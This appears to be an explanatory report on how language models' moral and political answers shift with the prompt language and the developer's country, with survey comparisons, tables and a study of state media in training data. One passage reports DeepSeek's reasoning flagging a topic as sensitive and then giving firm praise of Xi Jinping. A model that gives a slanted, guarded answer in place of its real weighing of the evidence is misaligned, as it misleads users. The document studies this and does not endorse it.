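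Changing the language of a moral or political question often changes a model's answer, but so far there is little sign that it reliably brings in the views of the people who speak that language. Neither Zahraei and colleagues, in the Middle East and North Africa, nor Barmettler, in Switzerland, found that using the local language generally brought answers closer to local opinion. Haslett and colleagues found that even models built in China had values closer to those of American respondents than to those of Chinese respondents.

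### The case for one verdict

Future models could reflect the values of each language's speakers more closely, so it matters whether that would be an improvement. If a model gets a sum right in English and wrong in Hindi, the difference is an error. Vicario and colleagues point out that moral questions are less clear, because a model that gives the same answers in every language could be robust or could be ignoring real differences between societies.

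One argument for giving everyone the same verdict comes from the philosopher R. M. Hare, who argued in *Freedom and Reason* (1963) that moral judgements are universalisable. If I call one act wrong, I must say the same of any other act that is like it in all relevant respects. The language used to describe an act is not a feature of the act. In the paternity-test case, the pregnant woman might ask in English about the ultimatum, and the parents in Chinese. A model whose verdict depends on the language could give each side a verdict in its favour, and at least one of those verdicts would be unjustified.

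Giving the same moral verdict in every language could also protect people. If texts in a language tend to excuse husbands who hit their wives, a woman who asks for advice in that language needs a clear answer more than most people do, and a model that had learned those excuses would not give her one.

Hare's principle allows advice to differ between countries when the facts differ. Refusing to support one's elderly parents does more harm in a country without public pensions, so a model that applies the same standard everywhere can judge the refusal more severely there. The principle does rule out different verdicts on the same refusal by the same person.

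But requiring consistency doesn't determine which verdict a model should give. A model could be wrong in every language, and if hundreds of millions of people used it, they would all get the same wrong answer. The results of Vicario and colleagues suggest that a uniform answer on abortion or homosexuality would in practice be close to the Western one, and people elsewhere could fairly ask who had chosen it.

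Iason Gabriel argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that developers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair, rather than try to find the true morality and build it in. Human rights are one candidate. They help with questions about torture or domestic violence, but much less with abortion, where both sides appeal to rights.

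Giving the same moral verdict in every language doesn't depend on any link between language and culture, so it isn't undermined by the fact that Arabic and Spanish are each spoken in many societies. The problem is that speakers of the same language disagree with each other. Many people in every country will think a single verdict on euthanasia is wrong, and they won't find it more acceptable because it is the same in other languages.

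### The case for local norms

In 1947, while the United Nations was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the executive board of the American Anthropological Association warned against presenting Western values as universal. It held that standards are relative to the culture they come from. In *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), Gilbert Harman argued that saying somebody ought to have acted differently makes sense only relative to an implicit agreement that the person shares with others. *One Model, Many Morals* takes a related position on language models and calls for training that connects the values a model applies to the language and cultural context of the question.

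There are good arguments for letting a language bring in the values of its speakers. Whether it is rude to refuse a gift, or selfish to move away from one's parents, depends partly on what the people around you expect, and good advisers know these expectations. Another argument is political and doesn't depend on relativism being true. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the models that people use everywhere, and it isn't obvious that their staff should settle moral questions for Egypt or Peru.

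However, local norms are no reason to let the language of the prompt decide a model's moral stance. A model that answers in Arabic can't follow the norms of both Morocco and Lebanon. The problem is even worse in English. Interviewers for the World Values Survey used English for 86 per cent of their interviews in Kenya and 55 per cent in Nigeria, so a model that took its values from English text would give many Kenyans and Nigerians the views of Americans and Britons. An Egyptian family living in Berlin might ask about the same quarrel in Arabic one day and German the next. Even a relativist would have no reason to want different answers, since the family's community is the same on both days.

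A more sensible version would depend on where the people in the story live or which community they belong to, and the model could ask if it didn't know. But people within each community also disagree. Chinese survey respondents, for instance, were divided over euthanasia. If a model took the majority's side, it would tell a Chinese user from the minority that they were wrong about their own society's morals, while an average of the two views would suit hardly anyone.

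Following the majority is also most dangerous for people the majority treats badly, such as a gay teenager in a country where most people condemn homosexuality. The anthropologists moved away from their early position, and in 1999 their association adopted a declaration supporting human rights.

Natale et al. (2025), in *Global AI Cultures*, want developers to pay more attention to culture, but they warn against the further risk of reducing a culture to a stereotype. Lu and colleagues tested an instruction to answer as "an average person born and living in China". It changes the answers, but it can easily lead to stereotyping because a billion people don't share one outlook.

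A model can keep much of what is attractive about local norms by describing them without adopting them. It could tell the teenager how their parents are likely to react and which laws apply, without agreeing that there is anything wrong with being gay. This is harder than giving a simple verdict because the model has to describe the local norms accurately, and the survey comparisons suggest that many models don't.

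### Setting out the disagreement

A model could also avoid choosing one set of values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to accommodate different values. An *Overton pluralistic* model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable.) A *steerable* model adopts a particular perspective when asked. A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a given population does.

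The three would respond differently if somebody in China asked about euthanasia. A distributional model that matched the World Values Survey would answer "never justifiable" to 43 per cent of users and "always justifiable" to 11 per cent. This would help predict survey results, but it would be a strange way to advise individuals, since each person would get an opinion at random. A steerable model would answer from whichever view the user chose, such as a Buddhist or a utilitarian one. An Overton pluralistic model would explain why some people think a dying patient should be able to choose death and why others think doctors must never kill, and leave the decision to the user.

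For contested questions, the Overton approach works better than the other views because the model doesn't need to guess a user's culture from their language or assume that all speakers of a language agree. It also leaves people free to make up their own minds, which matters more when one system advises so many of them.

Somebody still has to decide which answers are reasonable. If the model includes every widely held opinion, in some countries it will present arguments for wife-beating. If it leaves out opinions its developer finds unacceptable, the answer will still reflect the developer's values. The choice of opinions, their order and their tone could also vary with the language. A model might put the religious case against abortion first in Arabic and last in English, or describe it more sympathetically in one of them, without giving a verdict in either. To detect this, researchers would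 have to compare all three, which is harder than counting verdicts.

Many users also want an answer. Someone who asks whether it was wrong to read their partner's messages may find a survey of opinions useless, or take it as permission. For clear wrongs, a balanced summary misleadingly implies that informed people are divided. The approach therefore suits questions about euthanasia better than most of the family quarrels in Li and colleagues' studies, where people want a considered judgement as part of the help.

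### Letting answers vary, and saying so

Developers could instead accept that answers differ between languages and tell users so. Lu comes close to this in MIT Sloan's account, advising people to be aware that AI isn't culturally neutral and to choose the language of their prompts deliberately. A company advertising in China, for example, might do better to prompt the model in Chinese or explicitly ask for a Chinese perspective.

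One argument for disclosing the variation rather than removing it is that removing all of it could do harm. Nobody knows which of the conflicting answers to a contested question is right, and training a model to give the same answers in every language might just spread its English answers to the others. If the answers still differ and users know it, a bilingual user can ask in both languages and treat a conflict as a sign that the arguments are closely balanced. Anthropic has said it does not know how much variation is desirable, and a developer in that position can at least publish its measurements of the variation.

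Disclosure is useful only if it is specific, because a general notice that answers may vary by language gives users nothing to act on. Li and colleagues found, for example, that Ernie judges people more leniently when it reasons in Chinese. It would be more useful to tell users that, and how large the difference is. The developer should also avoid calling the Arabic answer "the Arab view", because it probably isn't an Arab view, and Arabic speakers don't all share one view.

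Disclosure may be least useful to the people with the most at stake. Someone who reads only Hindi can't check the answer in English, and a warning doesn't fix a Hindi answer that is worse because the model got the story wrong. Disclosure is also easier to defend for the insurance slogan than for the paternity test. An advertiser may well want a different slogan for each audience, but the woman and her boyfriend's parents are asking about the same ultimatum.

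## How Chinese, American and European models differ

Chinese and American models give much the same answers about personal morality, such as whether divorce is justifiable. They differ more on questions about governments and states, especially when the user writes in Chinese. Researchers have tested European models less than either. Almost all the models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may behave differently.

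### Personal morality

Haslett and colleagues compared ten Chinese and ten American models with 517 Chinese and 515 American people on the MFQ-2, and with 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American people on the 19 WVS questions about justifiable acts. The American models came from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the Chinese models from companies such as Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Moonshot. If developers passed on the values of their own societies, the Chinese models' answers should have been clearly closer to Chinese people's answers than the American models' were.

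To test this, the researchers took the cosine similarity between each model's answers and each person's, and fitted the equation

similarity = b₀ + b₁N + b₂O + b₃NO

Here N is +½ for a Chinese respondent and −½ for an American, and O is +½ for a Chinese model and −½ for an American one. The coefficient b₁ measures whether models in general are closer to Chinese people or to Americans, and b₃ measures how much this depends on the model's country. On the WVS questions, b₁ was −0.30 and b₃ was 0.03, so American models were about 0.315 closer to Americans than to Chinese people, and Chinese models were about 0.285 closer. On the MFQ-2, models were nearly 0.18 closer to Americans, with no sign that this gap was smaller for Chinese models.

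This comparison set the models' Chinese answers against those of Chinese people and their English answers against those of Americans, so the choice of language already gave the models their best chance of matching Chinese culture. The result is also surprising because Chinese rules require AI systems to reflect socialist values.

The researchers then varied the language separately, and also told models that they were Chinese or American. On the WVS, answering in a respondent's own language raised a model's similarity to that respondent by 0.042 on average. Taking on the respondent's nationality raised it by 0.038, and being developed in the respondent's country raised it by only 0.008. So switching to Chinese moves answers closer to those of Chinese respondents than switching to a Chinese model does, but both effects are small. A rough sum of the three effects suggests that a Chinese model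 answering in Chinese as a Chinese national would still be more similar to American respondents, by about 0.2.

Leaving out the six statements about care shrinks the lean on the MFQ-2 by about a third. Models from both countries rated these statements highest, as Americans did, while Chinese participants gave them only average ratings. On the WVS, four questions stand out. Chinese respondents found homosexuality and casual sex less justifiable than Americans did, and corporal punishment and claiming government benefits one isn't entitled to more justifiable. The models' answers were closer to the Americans' on all four. Chinese models even rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did, the reverse of the difference between the two populations. No single question accounts for more than about a tenth of the lean, so it doesn't depend on one controversial topic.

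The five models missing from the main WVS comparison because of refusals were Claude Opus 4, GPT-4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V2 and Baidu's Ernie 4.5. Ernie is the most worrying omission, because other research suggests that Baidu's models are closer to official Chinese views than Alibaba's. Ernie, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o did answer when given a nationality to imitate, and in an analysis that included all three, the same questions drove the lean towards Americans. However, the answers a model gives when imitating a Chinese citizen are not quite its default answers. The MFQ-2 results are better evidence here because they cover all 20 models.

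In an earlier study, *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) came to a different conclusion. They found that two Chinese models, Ernie and ChatGLM, leaned towards collectivist principles, while ChatGPT and Google's Gemini preferred individualist ones. They gave all four models 472 scenarios in Chinese, each based on a word for bad conduct in a Chinese dictionary of moral terms. Each scenario offered two incompatible choices that expressed different principles. They also gave these choices to thirty Chinese university students.

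The students are a weak basis for comparing cultures. Thirty people from one narrow group can't represent China, and the study had no American group, so it can't show whether any model is closer to Americans than to Chinese people. The students' choices were also more like those of the American models than those of the Chinese ones, so the results don't suggest that models reflect the people of their own country. According to Haslett and colleagues, the study used the students as a stand-in for Western people, on the assumption that young, educated people are more individualist. If that assumption is right, the students' choices are poor evidence of what most Chinese people would choose.

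The two Chinese models also seem to have been worse at the task. When Liu and colleagues asked whether the conduct each word describes was moral, ChatGPT called it immoral for 93 per cent of the words and Gemini for 85 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for ChatGLM and 69 per cent for Ernie. They then asked whether *not* behaving that way was moral. ChatGPT's two answers were consistent for 84 per cent of the words, but Ernie's were consistent for only 53 per cent. A model that often gives contradictory answers about whether something is wrong will produce an unreliable ranking of moral principles. ChatGPT may also have had an advantage because it wrote the first drafts of the scenarios.

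Both studies may be right about the models they tested, and Chinese models may have become more like American ones between 2023 and 2025. But the later study is much stronger because it covered 20 models instead of four and included thousands of respondents from both countries. The developer's country therefore seems to make little difference on personal morality.

### Bribes, taxes and private lies

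Surveys ask about acts in general, and models could still differ on particular cases. Powdthavee included one Chinese model, DeepSeek V3, in his two experiments on moral cases with and without institutions, and compared it with Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok. These are the average ratings in the first experiment, where 1 means unacceptable and 5 acceptable:

| | DeepSeek | Four American models |
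|---|---|---|
| Institutional cases in Chinese | 2.36 | 2.84 |
| Institutional cases in English | 2.71 | 2.94 |
| Private cases in Chinese | 2.12 | 1.79 |

Prompted in Chinese, DeepSeek was about half a point stricter than the American models on cases involving institutions, such as bribery and tax evasion, and a third of a point more permissive on private cases, such as deceiving a friend. In English, the gap on institutional cases was half as large.

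The second experiment, which used new scenarios, again found DeepSeek stricter than the American models about institutions, but it did not clearly confirm that DeepSeek was more lenient in private matters. In randomly chosen pairs of one DeepSeek rating and one American model's rating, both given in Chinese, the American model's rating of institutional cases was higher more often than it was lower, by 17 percentage points in the first experiment and 16 in the second. On private cases, DeepSeek's rating was higher more often, by 18 points in the first experiment but only 6 in the second, and chance could explain that 6-point gap.

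Powdthavee suspects that DeepSeek's developer moderates Chinese answers on corruption and government. The scores don't show this directly, because the institutional cases include civil disobedience and reporting an employer's wrongdoing as well as bribery and tax evasion. Most citizens share their government's disapproval of bribery, but disapproval of protest suits a government more than its critics, and the average combines the two. DeepSeek and GPT-4o also refused some of the institutional cases in Chinese, which may have affected their averages. The experiments included only one Chinese model, so the result may be specific to DeepSeek.

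### Issues involving China and the United States

The differences are easier to see when models write about the two states themselves. Lim and Röttger had two American models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, and two Chinese ones, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3, each respond to all 36,000 writing requests. Half of the 60 issues came from American news about China, such as Chinese control over Tibet. The other half came from Chinese news about the United States, such as the American approach to gun violence. Most answers in English were neutral. The table gives the share of wholly or mostly favourable answers minus the share of wholly or mostly critical ones, in percentage points:

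| Model | China, in English | China, in Chinese | US, in English | US, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −22 | +13 | +12 | +19 |
| Llama 3.3 | −28 | −11 | +3 | +8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | −18 | +23 | −6 | −14 |
| Qwen3 | −14 | +28 | −6 | −16 |

In English, all four models wrote more critically than favourably on the China issues, and the Chinese models were on average 9 points more favourable than the American ones. In Chinese, this gap grew to 24 points. DeepSeek's share of wholly favourable answers rose from 10.9 per cent in English to 30.2 per cent in Chinese, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 6.0 to 22.1 per cent. GPT-4o-mini, an American model, was thus more favourable in Chinese than DeepSeek, a Chinese model, was in English.

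On the American issues, the developer mattered more than the language. The Chinese models were less favourable than the American ones in both languages, by 13 points in English and 28 in Chinese.

Across all 60 issues, language had slightly more influence than country of origin. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.0663 between languages and 0.0559 between the two countries' models. If every answer were either favourable or critical, a divergence of 0.066 would correspond to a 65–35 split in one language becoming a 35–65 split in the other, and 0.056 to a reversal from about 64–36. The difference between the two effects is therefore tiny, though statistically significant, and could easily reverse with different issues or models.

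The effects of language and the developer's country of origin varied by issue. The Chinese models were more favourable or neutral than the American ones about the treatment of Uyghurs, control over Tibet, censorship of entertainment and Chinese cyber-espionage. Language mattered more than origin for Xi Jinping's approach to governance, China's response to Covid-19 and its push to make its own technology. GPT-4o-mini wrote mostly neutral texts about Xi's governance in English, but its most common stance in Chinese was supportive. Origin mattered more than language for American influence in Latin America, American economic policy and the American approach to natural disasters.

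Lim and Röttger conclude that models are more favourable to China and less favourable to the United States when prompted in Chinese. The claim about China fits all four models, but the overall figures support the claim about the United States only for DeepSeek and Qwen. The two American models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama, became slightly more favourable on the American issues in Chinese. One reason may be that a favourable answer on an American issue is not always favourable to America. The issues include closer cooperation between China and Russia against the United States, and a summit between China, Japan and South Korea. Both were among the issues on which GPT-4o-mini and Llama changed most between languages, and the models tended to view them more positively in Chinese. The results for the American issues therefore mix opinions of the United States with opinions of its rivals.

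On the China issues in Chinese, GPT-4o-mini and Llama differed by 24 points, as much as the American average differed from the Chinese average. The gap between the countries may therefore depend heavily on which models were chosen. The direction of the gap is more certain, because in each language both Chinese models were more favourable to China, and less favourable to the United States, than both American models. Refusals also differed by country, but on a small scale. On the China issues, switching to Chinese raised DeepSeek's refusal rate from 0.5 to 3.7 per cent and Qwen's from 1.7 to 5.3 per cent, while the American models stayed below 2 per cent.

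### Political figures

The same division between China's critics and its allies appears in a larger set of models. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024, published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, without asking the models for opinions. When they gave Claude the prompt "Tell me about Edward Snowden", for example, it wrote a short biography. They then showed Claude that text in a new conversation and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden, from "very negative" to "very positive". Claude answered "neutral".

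Buyl and colleagues compared Chinese models writing in Chinese with American models writing in English. The figures the American models described much more favourably were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Those the Chinese models favoured were mostly leaders of China, Russia, North Korea and the Soviet Union. This comparison changes the language and the developer together, so it exaggerates the effect of either one. But when they averaged the results across languages, a milder form of the difference remained. Western models were relatively positive about people associated with human rights, equality and minorities, and Chinese models were relatively critical of China's opponents.

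These differences are relative, because the researchers subtracted each group's overall average. The results show which figures a group of models rates higher than its usual level. A group could rate a dissident lower than it rates other people and still describe that person favourably. Each model also graded its own biographies, so two models could write equally warm texts and give them different grades. Having one independent judge grade all the texts would have separated differences in the writing from differences in the grading.

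Models from the same country can also differ greatly. In English descriptions, Gemini was more favourable than Grok to people associated with inclusion and sustainability, while Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty and central authority. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini. Among the Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen was relatively favourable to people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, and Baidu's model to those associated with central planning. Relative to other Chinese models, these two also leaned in opposite directions on the United States and Europe versus China and Russia. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu builds for the Chinese market while Alibaba wants to compete abroad. If so, a model's intended market may matter as much as its developer's country.

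Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, thinks the individual effects may be relatively small but could add up because so many people use these models (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*).

### National leaders and authoritarian values

Models' ratings of political leaders differ only partly by the developer's country. In March 2025, Chang, Weener and colleagues had DeepSeek, GPT-4o, Grok and a model from the French company Mistral rate six leaders on a scale of 1 to 5 (*Do language models favor their home countries?*, 2025). All four rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy positively and Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump negatively. The three Western models also rated Xi Jinping negatively, but DeepSeek rated him favourably on the economy and international relations and slightly below neutral on human rights.

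DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping more favourably than other models did, but it didn't favour him over other leaders, and it consistently rated Macron above him. When the researchers asked about countries, it gave its highest ratings to Taiwan and Japan, which would be unlikely if it simply repeated the Chinese government's views. Like GPT-4o, it became more favourable to China and Xi when prompted in Chinese.

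Chang and colleagues also looked at the reasoning DeepSeek wrote before rating Xi. It described the topic as highly sensitive and included an instruction to avoid commenting on domestic policies. The final answer then declared firm support for Xi's leadership. In a case like this, the rating may reflect which answer the model has learned to treat as safe more than how it weighs the evidence about Xi.

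Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, covered the leaders of 197 countries. They asked eight models 39 questions about each leader, adapted from opinion polls, and converted the answers to a scale from −1 (unfavourable) to +1 (favourable). They then grouped the leaders by whether their country was a democracy or an autocracy. The table shows how much higher each model rated democratic leaders on average:

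| Model | Country | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | United States | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | United States | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Grok 3 | United States | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek V3 | China | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3 | China | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Ministral 8B | France | 0.19 | 0.04 |

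In English, DeepSeek and Qwen preferred democratic leaders at least as strongly as four of the five American models did. In Chinese, DeepSeek's preference fell by about three quarters, but Llama's also fell, by half. All these preferences are weak, as a value of 0.15 is less than a quarter of the distance between neighbouring answers on the four-point scale the models used. Claude and Grok refused many questions, so their figures are less reliable.

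The same study measured authoritarian attitudes with the F-scale, a questionnaire from 1950 with statements such as "People can be divided into two distinct classes: the weak and the strong." Models rated each of its 30 statements from 1 to 6, with higher scores meaning more authoritarian answers. Every model scored higher in Chinese than in English, though the increase was statistically significant for only four of the eight, none of them from a Chinese developer. The highest score was 3.86, from the American model Llama when prompted in Chinese. That is close to the average of 3.84 for people in the 1950s, and above the midpoint of 3.5. Claude had one of the lowest scores, 1.89 in English.

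In a third test, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked models to name role models from 222 nationalities. On average across the models, 36 per cent of the political figures named in English were authoritarian, compared with 42 per cent in Chinese. DeepSeek had the lowest share in English, at 33 per cent. Some models probably took "role model" to mean an important person, since adding a definition that stressed good conduct reduced the share of authoritarian figures. None of the three tests suggests that Chinese models are generally more authoritarian than American ones. The Chinese models' distinctive answers seem to concern China and its rivals more than democracy itself.

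History questions also show how misleading a label such as "the American view" can be. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, gave models two rival national accounts of historical events and asked which was correct. The models could also say that both were equally correct or that both were wrong. On 14 events involving the United States and China, these were the percentages for each answer:

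| Model | Country | American account | Chinese account | Both correct | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | 81 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 29 | 24 | 43 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | China | 31 | 21 | 38 | 10 |
| GigaChat Max | Russia | 71 | 14 | 14 | 0 |

The American Llama and the Chinese Qwen answered almost identically, while the Russian GigaChat resembled GPT-4o-mini. There were too few events for the exact percentages to mean much, but the pattern clearly doesn't follow the developers' countries. It was also easy to override, since all four models chose the Chinese account at least 93 per cent of the time when Salnikov and colleagues told them to answer as a Chinese patriot. Explicitly telling a model to take the Chinese perspective is a much stronger instruction than telling it that it comes from China, which had little effect on the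 moral questionnaires.

### European models

Most of the evidence on European models concerns one French company, Mistral, so researchers cannot separate a European outlook from that company's own choices. They have also often used Mistral's models as another Western example, without asking whether they differ from American ones.

Buyl and colleagues tested two Mistral models, Mistral Large and Mixtral, and a German one, Teuken, but grouped them with the American models in a single Western bloc. Teuken's developers designed it to reflect European values better than models centred on English do. Its descriptions in French and Spanish stood apart from those of all the other models, at the progressive end of the range. This may reflect the design, but Teuken is a small model, with 7 billion parameters, and the study does not single out its English answers in the same way, so the outliers could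 also come from weak or unusual performance in French and Spanish.

Chang and colleagues found that Mistral's model did not rate Macron, the French president, higher than other models did. They compared languages only for DeepSeek and GPT-4o, though, so Mistral's model might still favour France when prompted in French. Like the American models, it rated Russia and China lowest. It and Grok were the least favourable to the United Nations, which doesn't fit the usual picture of a European outlook.

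Ministral 8B, a small Mistral model, was the only European model in the study by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, and it changed more between languages than any other. It gave authoritarian leaders an average score of −0.21 in English, the lowest of the eight models, and +0.28 in Chinese, the highest. Its average for democratic leaders also rose, from −0.02 to +0.31, so it rated the two groups almost equally in Chinese. However, among the political figures it named as role models, the authoritarian share fell from 43 per cent in English to 38 per cent in Chinese. These changes are more likely to reflect a small model's poor grasp of Chinese than its European origin.

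The language of the prompt can also change the answers of larger models, even when all the languages are European. In Barmettler's Swiss experiment, it changed Mistral Large's vote on half of the proposals, so the model's average position on Swiss politics is weak evidence of the values its developer gave it.

There is even less evidence about European models' personal morality. One of the four models in Aksoy's questionnaire study came from Mistral, but Aksoy compared languages, not developers. Haslett and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Simon Münker that compared models from the United States, France and China with people from the United States and South Korea. The study had no French participants, so it couldn't show whether the French model was closer to French people than the American models were. In the European Values Study, people across Europe have answered the same questions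 about divorce, abortion and euthanasia that Haslett and colleagues put to Chinese and American models, so the data for such a test already exist.

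## Where in training the differences arise

A model could pick up stances that vary by language, or that favour its developer's country, during pre-training or post-training. The pre-training explanation is that Chinese web pages describe China's government more favourably than English ones do, and a model trained on both repeats each view in the language it came from. The post-training explanation is that the differences come from the example answers and ratings used to turn a base model into a chat model.

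The main study behind each account is about governments and countries, so neither is good evidence about why a model would condemn the parents in the paternity-test case when prompted in English and support them when prompted in Chinese.

### State media in the training text

Waight, Yang and colleagues argue in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026) that governments already influence models through the text they put on the web, even models built by companies they don't control. The argument rests on six studies, five of them about China.

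The researchers first collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched for this "state-coordinated media" in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. They counted a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of the articles. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent of the total. The share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, but was close to the overall rate for football and the weather. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so the wording had spread widely across the Chinese web.

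Waight and colleagues point out that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. That is a little unfair, because it compares text copied anywhere on the web with pages on a single site. When they searched the same way for text shared with Wikipedia articles, the ratio fell to 12 to 1, which is still large.

Companies don't publish the text they train on, so the second study looked for signs that commercial models had been trained on state-coordinated media. The researchers chose 1,000 20-word phrases typical of such media and gave each model the first ten words. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and two Claude models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they did for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. In a test with longer passages, four of the five models closely reproduced Xi Jinping's message of condolence to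 Vladimir Putin after a plane caught fire at a Moscow airport. The models were therefore almost certainly trained on such text, but a model can memorise text without adopting the political views in it.

The third study tested whether this kind of text changes a model's answers. Waight and colleagues gave extra pre-training to copies of Llama 2 13B, a small open model originally trained on very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted news articles, another on unscripted articles from the same state-controlled press, matched by topic and date, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then trained each copy to answer questions, using about 6,700 examples, mostly in English, and asked it 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China's government than the answer from a baseline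 copy, which had the same question-answering training but no extra pre-training.

After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no change. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes. A version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country, while a version trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages still called it an autocratic state.

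The unscripted articles and the web pages also made the answers more favourable, but less so than the scripted articles did, so part of the effect comes from training on Chinese text of almost any kind. The state may have influenced this part too, because censorship also removes criticism from ordinary web pages, and the experiment therefore had no neutral Chinese text for comparison. The scripted articles also affected answers in other languages, most strongly in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the simplified Chinese of the articles.

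This is the only one of the six studies in which researchers changed a model's training data, but the effect it found is probably larger than the effect in commercial models. The articles were the last text Llama was trained on before its post-training, and more recent text tends to influence models more. Llama's training data also contained little other Chinese text to balance them. A repeat with Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results, so the effect isn't limited to one model, but its size in GPT or Claude is unknown.

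### Commercial models in Chinese and 37 other languages

If state media influences commercial models, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. To test this, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated each pair of answers into a single language, so that nine human raters couldn't tell which language each answer had come from. For questions about China, the raters found the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time. For questions about other countries and their leaders, the figure was 52.8 per cent, which is close to chance, but this average includes some answers that were clearly more favourable in Chinese and others that were clearly more favourable in English.

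With models as judges instead of people, the figure for China was 73 per cent for GPT-3.5, 84 per cent for GPT-4o, 69 per cent for Claude Sonnet and 88 per cent for the larger Claude Opus. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and Waight and colleagues have since repeated the comparison on newer ones. Real questions about Xi Jinping and the Communist Party, taken from ChatGPT conversations and Chinese question-and-answer sites, showed the same pattern.

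The sixth study covered 37 other countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its official language. This matters because a government can dominate the text in Vietnamese or Turkmen much more easily than the text in Spanish. The researchers asked four models about each country's government, institutions and leaders, in English and in the local language. Where the press is less free, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable than those in English. In countries with the freest press, the answers differed little or were slightly more critical in the local language.

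Countries with a free press differ from the rest in many other ways, such as wealth, so this correlation can't show that state media is the cause. The researchers ruled out one alternative explanation, that models are generally more positive in some languages. When they asked the models about the United States and China in the same languages, the pattern disappeared.

However, all these comparisons used finished commercial models, which had been through both stages of training. If OpenAI did most of its post-training in English, for example, that might have made GPT's English answers about governments more critical or more guarded, while leaving its Chinese answers closer to the pretraining data. The gap between languages would then depend on both stages.

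Differences between developers are also hard to trace to a stage of training. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1 gave answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o did on 99 per cent of their prompts, in English as well as in Chinese. DeepSeek may have pre-trained its model on more Chinese text, or it may have trained the model afterwards to give such answers.

### The same models before and after post-training

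Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tried to separate the two stages by testing seven open models in both base and chat versions. Each question described a conflict between two countries, and the model had to choose which had acted more justifiably. In one, a military aircraft from country A enters the airspace of country B, which shoots it down and kills the crew. A says the entry was a navigation error, and B says it was deliberate.

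The researchers asked in English, French and Chinese about all 28 pairings of eight countries. They swapped the order of the countries to cancel out any preference for the answer "A" or "B". They also asked which country had acted *less* justifiably, and kept only the 31 of 79 scenarios where the models usually gave opposite answers to the two questions, as they should.

Instead of counting answers, Bladon and Bent looked at the probability the model gave to each letter and calculated the log-odds:

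log-odds = ln( probability of choosing China / probability of choosing the other country )

A value of 0 means that both countries are equally likely. A value of +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 for China, and −1 means the same odds against it. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 as a base model, which is indistinguishable from neutral, and +2.91 as a chat model. Since e to the power of 2.91 is about 18, the chat model's odds were about 18 to 1 in China's favour, or a probability of 95 per cent. The whole shift is 3.06, which multiplies the odds by about 21. (The paper's abstract calls this an 18-fold shift, but 18 to 1 is where the chat model ended up.)

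These are the results for the four Chinese models in English:

| Model | Developer | Base model | Chat model | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

Post-training moved the three Western models, Llama 3, Gemma 4 and Mistral 7B, away from China by between 0.72 and 2.04. In total, six of the seven models moved in the direction expected from their developer's country. If the directions were random, a result at least this lopsided would occur one time in eight. A test that also accounted for the size of the shifts gave a p-value of 0.032, so the evidence for a general pattern is suggestive but not strong. GLM's base model also behaved so differently from the others that its developer may already have given it some post-training.

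Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, and the size of its preference depends on how one measures it. When Qwen could explain its reasoning in a sentence or two before choosing, it picked China and the other country almost equally often, because it tended to pick whichever country was labelled B. The probabilities behind those choices still favoured China, but only by about 2.3 to 1 (log-odds of 0.84). A user reading Qwen's answers would see much less favouritism than odds of 18 to 1 suggest.

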